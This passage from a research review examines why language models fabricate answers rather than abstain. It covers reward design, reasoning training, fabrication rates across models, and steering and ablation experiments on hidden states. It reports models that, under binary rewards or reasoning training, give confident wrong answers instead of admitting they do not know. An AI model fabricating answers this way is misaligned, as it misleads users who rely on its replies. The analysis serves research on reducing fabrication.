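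Both rewards score all fabricated answers the same. If a group contains only "Paul Newman" and "Spencer Tracy", both replies get −1 and the reward provides no training signal. The ternary reward can therefore teach abstention only on questions where the model already abstains some of the time, though it may then learn to abstain on other questions too.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and compared the two rewards with two ways of training on examples. One teaches the correct answer to every question. The other, R-Tuning, teaches "I don't know" wherever all of 256 sampled answers were wrong, much as Llama 3's factuality stage does. On test questions that the model had to answer from memory, the results were:

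| Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.1 | 44.5 | 15.4 |
| Correct answers as examples | 28.9 | 71.1 | 0.0 |
| R-Tuning | 25.8 | 39.5 | 34.7 |
| Binary reward | 42.8 | 57.2 | 0.0 |
| Ternary reward | 38.7 | 16.3 | 45.0 |

The binary reward eliminated abstentions, as expected from Kalai and colleagues' argument. Correct answers rose by less than 3 percentage points and wrong ones by almost 13, so most of the answers that replaced abstentions were wrong. The ternary reward reduced wrong answers by 28 points and correct answers by 1.4 points. R-Tuning also more than doubled the abstention rate, but it removed far more correct answers than wrong ones and generalised badly. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the R-Tuned model abstained 91 per cent of the time and got 2 per cent right, compared with 83 per cent right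 before training.

Results for the ternary reward vary between models. When Wei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B in the same way, its wrong answers across four question sets fell from 61 to 13 per cent, but its correct answers also fell, from 23 to 19 per cent.

A further experiment varied only the reward for abstaining, which comes close to the missing test of incentives. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and a for abstaining, answering has the higher expected reward when 2p − 1 > a, where p is the probability that the answer is correct. The threshold for p is therefore (1 + a)/2. The model abstained less than in the previous table because it now had retrieved documents.

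| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (binary) | 0 | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 (ternary) | 0.5 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Abstentions rose with every increase in the reward for abstaining, so the developer's choice of reward largely sets the balance. At higher rewards, a larger share of the withheld answers would have been correct. Raising the reward from −1 to −0.5 cut wrong answers by about 13 points and correct ones by 3, while raising it from 0 to 0.5 cut wrong answers by about 4 points and correct ones by 6. The theory predicts this, because the answers withheld in the last step should be those with a confidence between 0.5 and 0.75, which are more often right than wrong. These results come from one model, trained once for each reward.

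Wei and colleagues say that their method works partly by converting fabrications into abstentions, but they report totals rather than tracking individual questions. Their best evidence comes from a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method answers correctly. The model trained with the binary reward got nearly all of these questions wrong, while the one trained with the ternary reward abstained on 84.5 per cent and got 15.5 per cent wrong. Most of the abstentions must therefore be on questions where the binary-reward model fabricated an answer. However, this compares two trained models rather than one model before and after training, and the remaining wrong answers could be new ones.

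The pattern was different for questions that name two candidates, such as which of two things is larger. Wrong answers fell from 39.8 to 16.5 per cent, but abstentions rose only from 10.7 to 14.6 per cent, so most of the improvement came from more correct answers. With only two candidates, a model that rejects the wrong one must either abstain or give the right one.

### What reasoning training does to abstention

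Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers usually train them with rewards for correct final answers in subjects such as mathematics. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured how this training affects abstention. It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others leave out necessary information, such as a dog's weight in a question about its medicine. The main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstains.

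AbstentionBench compared two reasoning models with the chat models they were trained from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24 per cent less on average. Abstention also fell on mathematics and science questions, the subjects reasoning training is meant to improve. When a question lacked necessary information, the reasoning models often invented it and then solved the completed problem. Giving s1.1 more tokens to reason with made it more accurate on answerable questions but did not improve its abstention, which got worse on one mathematics set.

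In checkpoints of Tülu 3, an openly documented series built on Llama 3.1, training on example replies and then on preferences raised abstention in most categories. The last stage, which rewards answers that a program can check, lowered it again. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* describes a possible reason. In training on GSM8K, any reply without the matching number earns nothing, including an abstention. The reward seems to matter more than reinforcement learning itself, since the model that Wei and colleagues trained with the ternary reward got slightly more GSM8K problems right than before and fewer wrong.

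The written reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) supports this finding. It reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain when it can't.

AbstentionBench is only indirect evidence about fabrication, because nobody could answer most of its questions, whereas a person's birthday exists even if the model has not learned it. The judge that identified abstentions agreed with human labels 88 per cent of the time, and the study reports only totals. But the small trivia test described earlier gave a similar result for facts that a model lacks, as the model stopped abstaining once its reasoning was switched on.

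### How often current models fabricate

To compare models that know different amounts, one can ask how often a model answers wrongly when it does not give the right answer:

fabrication rate = wrong / (wrong + abstained).

In the SimpleQA figures above, o4-mini fabricated an answer in 99 per cent of the cases where it failed to give the right one (75/76), about three times the rate of gpt-5-thinking-mini, at 33 per cent (26/78). o4-mini was also the more accurate of the two.

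*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same measure, but adds partly correct answers to the denominator. Its 6,000 difficult questions come from fields such as law, health and software engineering, and models are instructed to answer only if they are confident. The website Live in the Future has reported 2026 results for some newer models. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

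| AA-Omniscience | Correct (%) | Fabrication rate (%) | Wrong, of all questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 26 | 22 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 64 | 39 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39 | 81 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 (extra-high reasoning) | 57 | 86 | 37 |

GPT-5.5 gives fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 because it answers more questions correctly, but its fabrication rate is higher. Live in the Future also reports rates of 36 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures are second-hand, and the companies have since released newer models, but they suggest that leading models still differed widely in 2026 in how often they guessed rather than abstained when they lacked an answer.

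Small models differ in the same way. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), which asks about people, places and other entities, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both gave acceptable answers to 38.8 per cent of questions. Llama gave wrong answers to 30.0 per cent and Gemma to 58.7 per cent, so Llama abstained on about 31 per cent and Gemma on about 3 per cent. This fits the earlier evidence that Llama 3 models abstain more readily than Gemma 2 on open questions.

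The fabrication rate has two weaknesses. Each model's rate covers a different set of questions, and those a knowledgeable model misses may be harder or more misleading than those a weaker model misses. The rate also doesn't penalize over-abstention, since a model that never answers has a rate of zero. The main AA-Omniscience score, correct answers minus wrong ones as a percentage of all questions, has a similar problem. A model that abstained on every question would score 0 and would have ranked fourth among the 36 models tested.

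The choice between Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5.5 depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If each wrong answer loses L points, Haiku scores about 16 − 22L and GPT-5.5 about 57 − 37L, so GPT-5.5 is better until L reaches about 2.7, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.73. Both scores are far below zero by then, and someone who can't check the answers another way would do better to use neither model.

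## Steering a fabricating model towards abstention

Training changes how often a model fabricates by changing its weights, and most training studies report only totals. Steering leaves the weights unchanged and pushes on the model's hidden state instead, so a researcher can ask the same model the same question with and without the push and compare the replies. Kazei did this to test whether a push along a single direction can turn most of a small model's fabrications into abstentions.

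### Why the question set includes old, obscure facts

ConfabQA has 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 488 ask about events after the end of the models' training data. The rest ask about earlier facts, of which 143 are well known and 153 are obscure. Without the obscure questions, a model would get most of the old questions right and most of the new ones wrong, so a probe trained to predict correct answers could score well just by detecting that a question mentions 2025.

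The obscure questions weaken this link, because their answers were probably in the training data but Qwen3-1.7B usually failed to give them. It answered 62 per cent of the well-known questions correctly, 33 per cent of the obscure ones and about 20 per cent of those about later events.

They are less useful for studying abstention, because Qwen abstained only on questions about later events. Kazei therefore also compared abstentions with wrong answers on those questions alone.

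An automated check of 400 questions about later events flagged 22 for a wrong reference answer or a false premise and 43 as ambiguous, but nobody has verified the check. According to their recorded dates, 107 of the supposedly later events took place before the official cutoff.

### Predicting an abstention before the first word

At each layer, Kazei reduced the hidden states at the last token of the prompt to the 16 directions along which they varied most, then trained a probe on the reduced states to predict whether the model would abstain or give a wrong answer.

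For Qwen there were 147 abstentions and 402 wrong answers, so always predicting a wrong answer would be right 73.2 per cent of the time. The best probe, at layer 28, was right 89.4 per cent of the time. But a classifier can also learn a lot from the question, so Kazei trained four that never saw the hidden state. The first used the question's words and word pairs, and the second used simple features such as its length and any year it mentioned. The third added the subject area to those features, and the fourth also added the category (well-known, obscure or later). He then subtracted the accuracy of the best of the four from the probe's:

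| Abstention or wrong answer | Probe (%) | Best question-only classifier (%) | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.4 | 82.0 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 83.9 | 67.6 | 16.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.8 | 93.6 | 2.2 |

Llama's margin is within the variation between test groups. It could not have been much larger, because Llama abstained on nearly every later event it failed on, which makes the outcome easy to predict from the question. When abstentions and other replies were equal in number, the probe beat the best question-only classifier by 18.4 points on PopQA and 25.4 on TriviaQA. Llama's hidden state therefore contains information about a coming abstention that is not available from the question alone.

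Qwen's margin rose to 9.6 points when the comparison included only later events. But the margin over the word-based classifier fell from 7.7 to 3.9 points when the labels came from the second grader, Gemini with web search.

Some margin at layer 28 is unsurprising, because the model computes its first token directly from that state. Kazei found that the ten tokens the probe's direction favours most are all versions of "as", in English or Chinese. Qwen's abstentions nearly always begin with "As of my knowledge cutoff" or something similar, so the probe seems to detect mainly that the model is about to write "As".

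A probe for correct answers did much worse. For Qwen, its margin over reading the question was 2.4 points on all questions and −2.5 on the obscure ones, so it had no clear advantage. This makes it harder to push Qwen towards abstention only when it is about to be wrong.

### A single push on Qwen

Kazei tested steering on 30 later-event questions that Qwen had answered wrongly, 30 on which it had abstained and 30 it had answered correctly. He added a multiple of the probe's direction to the hidden state after the last layer, only at the last token of the prompt. Qwen then wrote the rest of its reply without further steering. The table gives the size of the push as a multiple of the hidden state's average length, with positive numbers indicating a push towards abstention. The other figures are percentages of the 30 questions in each group.

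| Original reply | Result | −1.2 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Begins with an opener | 0 | 3 | 10 | 50 | 97 | 100 |
| Wrong | Abstention | 10 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 30 | 30 |
| Abstention | Abstention | 17 | 40 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Abstention | Wrong | 77 | 53 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct | Correct | 93 | 100 | 100 | 87 | 57 | 53 |
| Correct | Wrong | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 30 | 33 |

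At +0.9, nearly every reply to the 30 questions originally answered wrongly began with an opener, but only 9 became abstentions (30 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 15 to 49 per cent). Doubling the push did not increase the number of abstentions.

The push also damaged correct answers. At +0.9, 9 of the 30 correct answers became wrong and about 4 became abstentions. Of the 30 wrong answers, 9 became abstentions and at most 3 became correct. The total number of wrong answers therefore went from 30 to between 27 and 30, so the push created nearly as many as it removed. The balance would be somewhat better in practice, since Qwen gets more ConfabQA questions wrong than right.

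Steering away from abstention had a much cleaner effect. At −1.2, 77 per cent of the abstentions became wrong answers, while 93 per cent of the correct answers stayed correct. Only about 2 of the 30 abstentions became correct answers, so the model had generally not been abstaining on questions it could answer correctly. When Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B away from abstention, about half of the added answers were correct, but those were multiple-choice questions, and many concerned facts the model could identify. Qwen's abstentions here mostly concern events that happened after its training data ends.

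To see how large these pushes are, let u be the direction scaled to length one, c the cosine of the angle between the hidden state and u (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles), and ρ the push as a multiple of the state's length. After the push, the cosine is

(c + ρ) / √(1 + 2cρ + ρ²).

Before any push, c averages 0.36 for abstentions and 0.10 for wrong answers. A push of 0.3 raises the average for wrong answers to about 0.37, almost the same as for natural abstentions, yet only half of the pushed replies began with an opener. The hidden states that lead to abstentions must therefore differ from the others in more than their alignment with this direction. A push of 0.9 reliably produces openers, but it raises c to about 0.71, twice the natural value for abstentions and well beyond what is typical of the unaltered model.

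Control directions had much less effect. Kazei tested three random directions and the direction of a probe trained on shuffled labels. At −0.3, these left 29 or 30 of the 30 abstentions in place, whereas the three abstention directions he tested left only 6 to 12. On the wrong answers, pushes of up to +0.9 along the control directions produced at most 13 per cent abstentions. The direction clearly matters, although some of the 30 per cent may come from disturbing the state in any direction.

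Qwen3-1.7B also graded the steered replies. A model from the Claude family regraded 60 of them without seeing the first labels and agreed on 85 per cent, with disagreements in both directions. As noted earlier, Qwen sometimes labels a false denial as an abstention. Some of the 9 conversions may be false denials, in which case steering only replaced one falsehood with another in those replies.

### Writing the opener instead of steering

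Kazei also tried setting the first token of the reply without changing the hidden state. When the reply to each of the same 30 wrongly answered questions began with "As", the model abstained on 11 (37 per cent), compared with 30 per cent from pushing the hidden state. When the reply began with "No", it abstained on 8 and answered 2 correctly.

Kazei takes this agreement as a sign that the push works entirely through the first token. In Qwen, the experiment's design practically guarantees this. The push comes after the last layer, so no layer processes the altered state, and the model computes the following tokens from information stored in the layers below. The push can therefore influence the rest of the reply only by changing the first token. If a push and a forced opener both produce "As", the continuation should be identical apart from rounding. The small difference in the abstention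 rate presumably arises because the push sometimes selects another opener, such as "There".

The control still makes the steering result easier to interpret. When a reply to one of these questions begins with "As", Qwen goes on to abstain about a third of the time. In the reverse push, preventing the model from starting with its usual opener was enough to turn most of its abstentions into wrong answers.

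### What comes after the opener

About two-thirds of the pushed replies began like an abstention but still gave a wrong answer. In one example from Kazei, the model was asked who directed the 2024 film *Emilia Pérez*. The correct answer is Jacques Audiard, but the unaltered model named Luis Llosa. With a push of +0.9, the model began its reply with "As of 2024" and then named Miguel Ángel Martínez. Doubling the push produced the same reply.

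This is a replacement, though a count of openers would record it as a success.

The paper does not report how many of the other replies repeated the original wrong answer and how many gave a new one, and its grading puts both in the same class. The new director fits the account in which several candidates are almost equally likely, since a change in the preceding words could then change which one is most likely. But one printed example cannot show whether this happened in most of the replies or only a few.

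Unaltered models also use openers in this way. Llama 3.2 3B fabricated answers to only 12 of the later-event questions. All 12 replies began with an opener, typically a statement that the model was not aware of something, followed by "However, I can tell you that" and a wrong answer.

All the fabrications in the Qwen steering experiment concerned later events, the only type of question on which Qwen also abstained. Nobody has reported how steering affects answers to questions about old facts, such as the one about the 1968 Academy Award. Qwen could well be less likely to continue from "As of" to an abstention on these questions, because it never abstained on them before steering.

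### Three directions that produce the same opener

The probe's direction is not the only one that can produce the opener. Kazei also decomposed Qwen's hidden states with a sparse autoencoder, which represents each state with 50 of its 32,768 features. He ranked the features by how strongly the autoencoder activated them for the probe's direction, how closely they aligned with that direction, and how much more active they were on abstentions than on wrong answers. Only feature 2191 ranked in the top eight on all three measures. It is active on every abstention and on 49 per cent of the wrong answers, and it favours the same "as" tokens as the probe.

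Shifting the state along this feature by about a quarter of the state's length made an opener the most likely first token for 11 of 30 wrongly answered questions. A shift of just under half did so for all 30 (95 per cent confidence interval 88 to 100 per cent). Yet the share of replies graded as abstentions was again 30 per cent, as one would expect if the feature mainly selects the first token.

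Kazei found the third direction by optimisation, training only the steering vector to make the openers as likely as possible on half of the wrong answers. He compared all three directions on the 201 wrong answers in the other half. With a push of 0.3 times the state's length, the probe's direction produced an opener in 35 per cent of cases, the feature in 91 per cent and the optimised vector in 100 per cent.

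The angles between these directions are large. The feature and the optimised vector are 50 degrees apart, the probe and the optimised vector about 77, and the probe and the feature 81, not far from a right angle. They can still have the same effect because the score of a token such as "As" depends mainly on how far the hidden state extends along that token's own vector w. Ignoring the final rescaling, a push of size α along u changes the score by

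α(w·u) = α‖w‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between u and w. At 75 degrees, cos θ is about 0.26, so the push raises the score at about a quarter of the maximum rate. A larger push makes up the difference. "The abstention direction" is therefore a misleading phrase for Qwen, since many directions will produce the opener if the push is large enough.

A probe that predicts abstentions well can also steer poorly. Kazei trained a probe on the hidden states before the model's final rescaling step, and it was right 88.9 per cent of the time, almost the same as the original. But at 0.9 times the state's length, its direction produced openers in only 41 per cent of the held-out cases, compared with 92 per cent for the original.

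Another feature, associated with words such as "Sorry", is active on 97 per cent of the abstentions. Steering the model along this feature produced no apologies in 60 replies, but it made some replies begin with "There", and some of those became abstentions. A feature that usually accompanies an abstention may therefore contribute little to producing its opening word.

Declining for safety reasons appears to involve a different direction from abstaining. *Two Refusals or One?* reports that the two directions are almost at right angles in Llama, with an average cosine of 0.049.

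### No feature for fabrication

Kazei searched all 32,768 features for one that marks wrong answers the way feature 2191 marks abstentions, but found none. The feature that best separated wrong answers from correct ones responds to words about winning awards. It was active on 22 per cent of wrong answers, 1 per cent of correct answers and no abstentions. Its activation was strongest on obscure questions about Best Picture winners, a subject Qwen is bad at. Other candidates responded to Nobel Prizes or to the phrasing of a question. The features that were more typical of wrong answers than of abstentions were also active on correct answers.

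He concludes that Qwen fabricates when it attempts to answer as usual but the fact is missing, with no separate internal state involved. That would explain why there is a direction towards the opening words of an abstention, which can be the same every time, but no equivalent for fabrication, since a fabricated answer can start with almost anything.

A serious weakness of the search is that the autoencoder was trained on the base version of Qwen, and its reconstructions accounted for only about half of the variation in the chat model's hidden states. A sign of fabrication could lie in the other half, or be spread over many features. The search also covered only the state before the first token, so it would miss a sign that appears only after the model begins its answer.

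### Gemma and Llama

Kazei steered Gemma 2 2B at layer 19 of 26. The later layers process the altered state, so steering there can affect more than the choice of the first token.

His first run turned 87 per cent of wrong answers into abstentions, but the steering vector was about six times as long as the hidden state. An equally long vector in the opposite direction also turned 40 per cent into abstentions, and some replies began with garbled words in other languages. Even longer vectors towards abstention lowered the rate to 57 per cent. The 87 per cent therefore can't be attributed to the direction alone.

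The better evidence comes from the rerun described earlier, which used pushes shorter than the hidden state. The abstention direction turned 30 to 40 per cent of wrong answers into abstentions, more than either random direction did. Pushes of these sizes in the opposite direction left at least 26 of Gemma's 30 abstentions intact. Qwen's abstentions were much easier to disrupt, possibly because they depend on one family of openers, while only 53 per cent of Gemma's unaltered abstentions began with an opener on Kazei's list.

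Kazei reports no forced-opener control for Gemma, so it is unclear whether Gemma's conversions also depend on the first words. He doesn't count replacements for Gemma either.

The Llama experiment provides little evidence about the direction. It tested only 12 fabrications, with pushes about eight times as long as the hidden state. Pushing one way turned 75 per cent of them into abstentions, and pushing the opposite way turned 83 per cent into abstentions, so the size of the push probably caused most of the changes. The push away from abstention also turned 3 of 15 abstentions into fabrications. In one case, the model's first answer was that it knew of no such Marvel film. It then answered "X-Men '97", but the correct answer was *Deadpool & Wolverine*.

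Llama models do respond to some forms of steering. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) added a direction for knowledge-based abstention to models from the same three families and found that abstention increased most in Llama and least in Gemma. The models accepted the test prompts without steering, so the increase shows that the direction can induce abstention, but not that it acts specifically on fabricated answers.

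Kazei steered only models with about 3 billion parameters or fewer, and used the largest model in the study, Qwen3-4B, only to compare how well probes predict correct answers.

### Steering on invented entities

Ardoin and colleagues avoided the problem of imperfect reference answers by asking about things that do not exist. Their 1,510 questions cover eight categories, including proteins, airports, celebrities and law. Each category mixes real and invented names. They searched the web for the invented names to make sure nothing substantial came up.

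To find a direction in Llama 3 8B, they recorded the layer-14 hidden state just before the first token of the reply. They then applied sparse principal component analysis, which finds a few directions that capture much of the variation between states while leaving many of the 4,096 entries at zero. They averaged the compressed states for real and invented names and mapped each average back to full size. If P compresses a state and P⁺ maps it back, the direction towards fabrication is

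v = P⁺(mean of P(h), invented) − P⁺(mean of P(h), real).

This direction separates questions by subject, whereas Kazei's separates them by how the model responded. But Llama did not always fabricate when a name was invented. Asked about a non-existent film called *Echoes of a Silent Moon*, the unaltered model replied that there was no evidence of it. The direction may therefore represent unfamiliarity rather than a tendency to fabricate.

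Ardoin and colleagues tested whether the distinction carries over between subjects. A classifier trained only on celebrities correctly sorted 95.8 per cent of questions in the other categories into real and invented, while one trained on medical questions managed 51.2 per cent, barely better than chance. They also trained classifiers on prompts that needed no facts. One of these, trained on prompts asking for the last letter of the same celebrities' names, scored 50.3 per cent on the other categories, so the successful classifiers were not simply reacting to odd-looking names. The researchers did not train question-only classifiers, as Kazei did, so their study does not show how much of the distinction could be learned from the full question.

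The steering experiment applied the direction found with celebrities to the other categories, at layer 14 throughout the reply. Pushing towards abstention steadily reduced fabrications about invented things. Moderate pushes had little effect on replies about real things, but extreme pushes made the model claim not to know them. Pushing the other way increased fabrication up to a point, then reduced it, perhaps because stronger pushes disrupted the text. There was no random-direction control, but pushing in opposite directions had opposite effects over most of the range, so the size of the push cannot explain the result.

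The claim that real facts survive moderate steering needs more caution. The judge was a Llama 3 model that matched human labels 95 per cent of the time, but its printed instructions were only to check whether a reply contains information about the entity. A reply would therefore pass even if steering had turned a correct fact into a wrong one. In Kazei's experiment, where the grader did have reference answers, changing a correct answer to a wrong one was the most common kind of damage to correct answers.

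The printed examples show both conversion and replacement:

| Invented entity | Unaltered reply | Pushed towards abstention | Pushed towards fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actomorphin, a protein | A hormone that reduces inflammation | No information found | A hormone that regulates muscle contraction |
| Provisional Equity Amendment Act of 1967 | A South African law against inequality | Does not appear to be real | A US law on property |
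| "Chorkle", an English word | Not a recognised word | Not a recognised word | A mix of a chuckle and a snort |

In the first two rows, the push towards abstention turns the fabrication into an abstention, while the opposite push replaces it with another fabrication. In a further example, about a supposed actor called Alejandro Chávez, the push towards fabrication only partly replaces the answer. He is still a Mexican television actor, and only one of the two series that the model credits him with changes. Ardoin and colleagues selected these examples and did not count replacements, so the table cannot show how common each outcome is.

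In the printed examples from Ardoin and colleagues, no push towards abstention led to a new fabrication, whereas Kazei's push on Qwen changed Luis Llosa into Miguel Ángel Martínez. The length of the push could explain this. Ardoin and colleagues pushed in the middle of the network and kept pushing as the reply continued, so the push was still active when the model reached the point of inventing a detail. Kazei's push lasted only one token. But the questions differ too. A model can recognise "Actomorphin" as an unfamiliar name, whereas *Emilia Pérez* is a real film and the question about it looks answerable. Kazei proposes a push at every token as future work. Applying it to ConfabQA and recording each wrong name would show whether the sustained push or the invented names explain the different results.

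A sustained push also has more chances to garble the text. Ardoin and colleagues tested for this at two to four times the strength of a typical moderate push, using a repetition check and a model that judged whether a coherent person could have written the reply. For the same reduction in fabrication, their sparse direction produced fewer incoherent replies than a plain difference of averages did. Incoherence still became common at the strongest settings, and a garbled reply may count as neither a fabrication nor a useful abstention.

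The effect also appeared in three other models. Qwen2.5 14B showed fewer side effects on real entities than Qwen2.5 7B. In Falcon-Mamba 7B, which does not use attention, directions from most categories did not transfer to the others. The direction from the protein questions did, and steering with it changed how often the model fabricated.

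## Interventions after which the model still fabricates

Changing a model's internal state can leave it fabricating as often as before, or more often. Few of the researchers who found this were specifically trying to produce abstentions, and most reported only totals.

### Removing recognition features

Ferrando and colleagues had found recognition features in Gemma 2. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino looked for similar features in Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger reasoning model. The best feature, at layer 31, distinguished known names from unknown ones with an AUROC of 0.814, even across different types of entity. An ordinary probe (0.887) and a simple difference of averages (0.859) did about as well, given the uncertainty in all three figures. But steering with the feature did not better match the model's abstentions to the questions it could not answer.

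Vicentino then ablated 200 features together, about 0.3 per cent of those in the autoencoder. The effect differed from that of ablating random sets of 200 by four to eight standard deviations, so the intervention succeeded by that test. But a Claude model that graded the answers rated those about known entities as worse than before. The last row below is calculated from the other two.

| Questions about known entities | Before (%) | After ablation (%) |
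|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 62 | 77 |
| Correct | 8 | 0 |
| Neither | 30 | 23 |

After the ablation, wrong answers rose by 15 percentage points and correct ones fell by 8, so at least 7 points of the rise came from replies that had been neither correct nor wrong. Vicentino does not describe those replies in the abstract. If they were abstentions, the ablation turned some abstentions into fabrications, as happened when Kazei pushed Qwen3-1.7B away from abstention. They could also have been vague or unfinished.

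Only 38 per cent of the original replies were not wrong. Assuming the two runs used the same questions, even if all of these replies became wrong, another 39 per cent of the questions must have got a wrong answer both times. The model may have repeated its original answers to those questions or replaced them with different fabrications.

Vicentino concludes that the ablation found a circuit for inducing hallucination rather than a way to calibrate abstention. A simpler explanation is that the ablation damaged recall. In Gemma 2, steering towards "unknown" reduced the model's attention to the name it was retrieving facts about, and removing recognition features could do something similar in Qwen. This would explain the lost correct answers, but not why the model kept answering. However, accuracy was only 8 per cent before the ablation, which is very low for entities the model supposedly knows.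 The questions may have asked for obscure details, or the grading may have been strict. Either would make the fall to zero weak evidence about recall in general.

### Errors that steering changes but does not correct

A more direct approach is to compare the hidden states behind right and wrong answers, then shift the wrong ones towards the right ones. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) tried this with Llama 3.1 8B on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions.

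Liu focused on errors the model could have avoided. The model answered each question ten times, writing out its reasoning. If at least six answers were correct, Liu labelled the wrong ones "overthinking", as a name for the pattern rather than a claim about its cause. These errors made up 31 per cent of all wrong answers and resemble the recoverable errors Kim and colleagues studied.

A probe on the hidden state at the end of the reply distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6 per cent accuracy, only slightly better than the 66.7 per cent achieved by always guessing the more common class. Another probe distinguished overthinking from correct answers more clearly, with 81.5 per cent accuracy.

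Liu then tried 29 steering configurations on 1,273 test questions, varying the direction, strength and layers, but none reliably raised accuracy. The added vector was typically about 17 per cent as long as the hidden state. Steering matched to the type of error changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −2.8 to 2.4), and steering along a direction common to all the error types lowered it by 12.1 points. Nine configurations on Qwen2.5-7B changed accuracy by less than a point either way. Steering towards refusal did work, so the failure to raise accuracy was probably not due to a fault in the code.

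Liu reran three conditions and found that steering had changed 38 to 56 per cent of the answers. Under the common direction and the one specific to overthinking, the model lost between 2 and 3.6 correct answers for every error it corrected.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how often one wrong option replaced another. Suppose the rerun with the common direction lost the same 12.1 points as the original run. If the model lost r correct answers for every error it corrected, the two kinds of change together affected

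12.1 × (r + 1)/(r − 1)

per cent of the questions. This is 36 per cent if r is 2 and 21 per cent if r is 3.6. But at least 38 per cent of the answers changed. On a multiple-choice question, any other change must be a switch between two wrong options, unless the software could not read one of the answers. By this estimate, between 2 and 35 per cent of the questions had one wrong answer replaced by another. Some of those switches would have happened without steering, because the program chose its words with a little randomness.

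The model could hardly abstain in this test, because the instructions told it to give a final answer and the options did not include "I don't know". The experiment therefore shows that steering failed to correct errors, but not whether the same steering would produce abstentions on open-ended questions.

### The entanglement argument

Liu's explanation is that the error signal is entangled with the computation that answers the question. A probe can read the signal despite this, but steering along the same direction also changes whatever else the model uses that direction for.

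The argument starts by comparing directions. Liu calculated one for each of three types of error (overthinking, a factual mistake and a break in the reasoning) by subtracting the average state for that error from the average state for correct answers. The average of the three is a shared direction, s. The specificity of a direction v is the share of its squared length that s does not account for:

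specificity = ‖v − proj(v)‖² / ‖v‖²,

where proj(v) is the part of v that lies along s. For overthinking, the figure is about 0.12, which puts the direction only about 20 degrees from s. Pushing against overthinking is therefore almost the same as pushing against errors in general. The direction for refusal has a specificity of 0.999, and Liu suggests that high specificity might predict which directions can steer a model.

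This ratio is weaker evidence than it appears. If three directions of equal length all have the same cosine c with one another, each has a specificity of

2(1 − c)/3.

Liu's three directions have an average cosine of 0.82, which gives a specificity of 0.12. This low specificity therefore reflects only that the three types of error differ from correct answers in similar ways. It doesn't show that the model uses the shared direction, s, to answer questions. The score for refusal is not a fair comparison, since the refusal direction did not contribute to s. A random direction in Llama's 4,096-dimensional space would also score almost 1.

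Liu's ablation experiment is better evidence. Removing the overthinking direction at layer 16 corrected 131 answers but made 177 correct ones wrong, a net loss of 3.6 percentage points in accuracy. Removing a random direction instead raised accuracy by an average of 0.3 points across ten such directions. So the overthinking direction matters for answering. Liu acknowledges that it may be a necessary part of correct reasoning rather than an error signal mixed with something useful. Either way, shifting activations by a fixed amount along it would disturb correct answers as well as wrong ones.

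Timing may also contribute to the failure. At the end of the question, before the reply began, the probe for overthinking was right 54.4 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. Most of the signal therefore develops during the reply, and a fixed adjustment cannot adapt to it. Liu also trained a small network to adjust each hidden state differently. It corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 correct ones wrong, a gain of 2.8 points, but this is one positive result among many tests and needs replication.

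### Withholding the answer instead

A probe that is not useful for steering can still help decide when to withhold an answer. Liu trained such a probe to predict from the finished reply whether the answer was correct, so that a program could withhold the answers the probe rated least likely to be correct. On the test questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.610, compared with 0.569 for the best of five simple measures of uncertainty.

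Using the probe to withhold 40 per cent of the answers raised accuracy among the rest from 66.8 to 72.3 per cent. Of the 1,273 answers, it withheld about 211 wrong ones and 298 correct ones. Withholding the same number at random would remove about 169 wrong answers, 42 fewer. Comparing ten answers to the same question works considerably better (an AUROC of 0.804) but takes ten times as much computation.

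When a program withholds a model's wrong answer from the user, the model still gives that answer. A new fabrication can't replace it, because the program shows the user either the original answer or none.

### Neurons associated with wrong answers

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, also compared right and wrong answers, but looked for individual neurons. They asked six open models questions from TriviaQA, repeating each question ten times. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without ever saying "I don't know". They used GPT-4o to mark the words that contained the answer.

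At each token, they measured a neuron's contribution as

‖output due to the neuron‖ / ‖total output of its feed-forward layer‖.

They averaged this over the answer words and, separately, over the rest of the reply. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the answer words of wrong replies from everything else, using a penalty that pushed most neurons' weights to zero. Fewer than 0.1 per cent of the neurons kept positive weights, and these are the "H-Neurons".

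On balanced sets of new replies, classifiers that used these neurons beat classifiers that used equal numbers of random neurons, with one exception among the results below:

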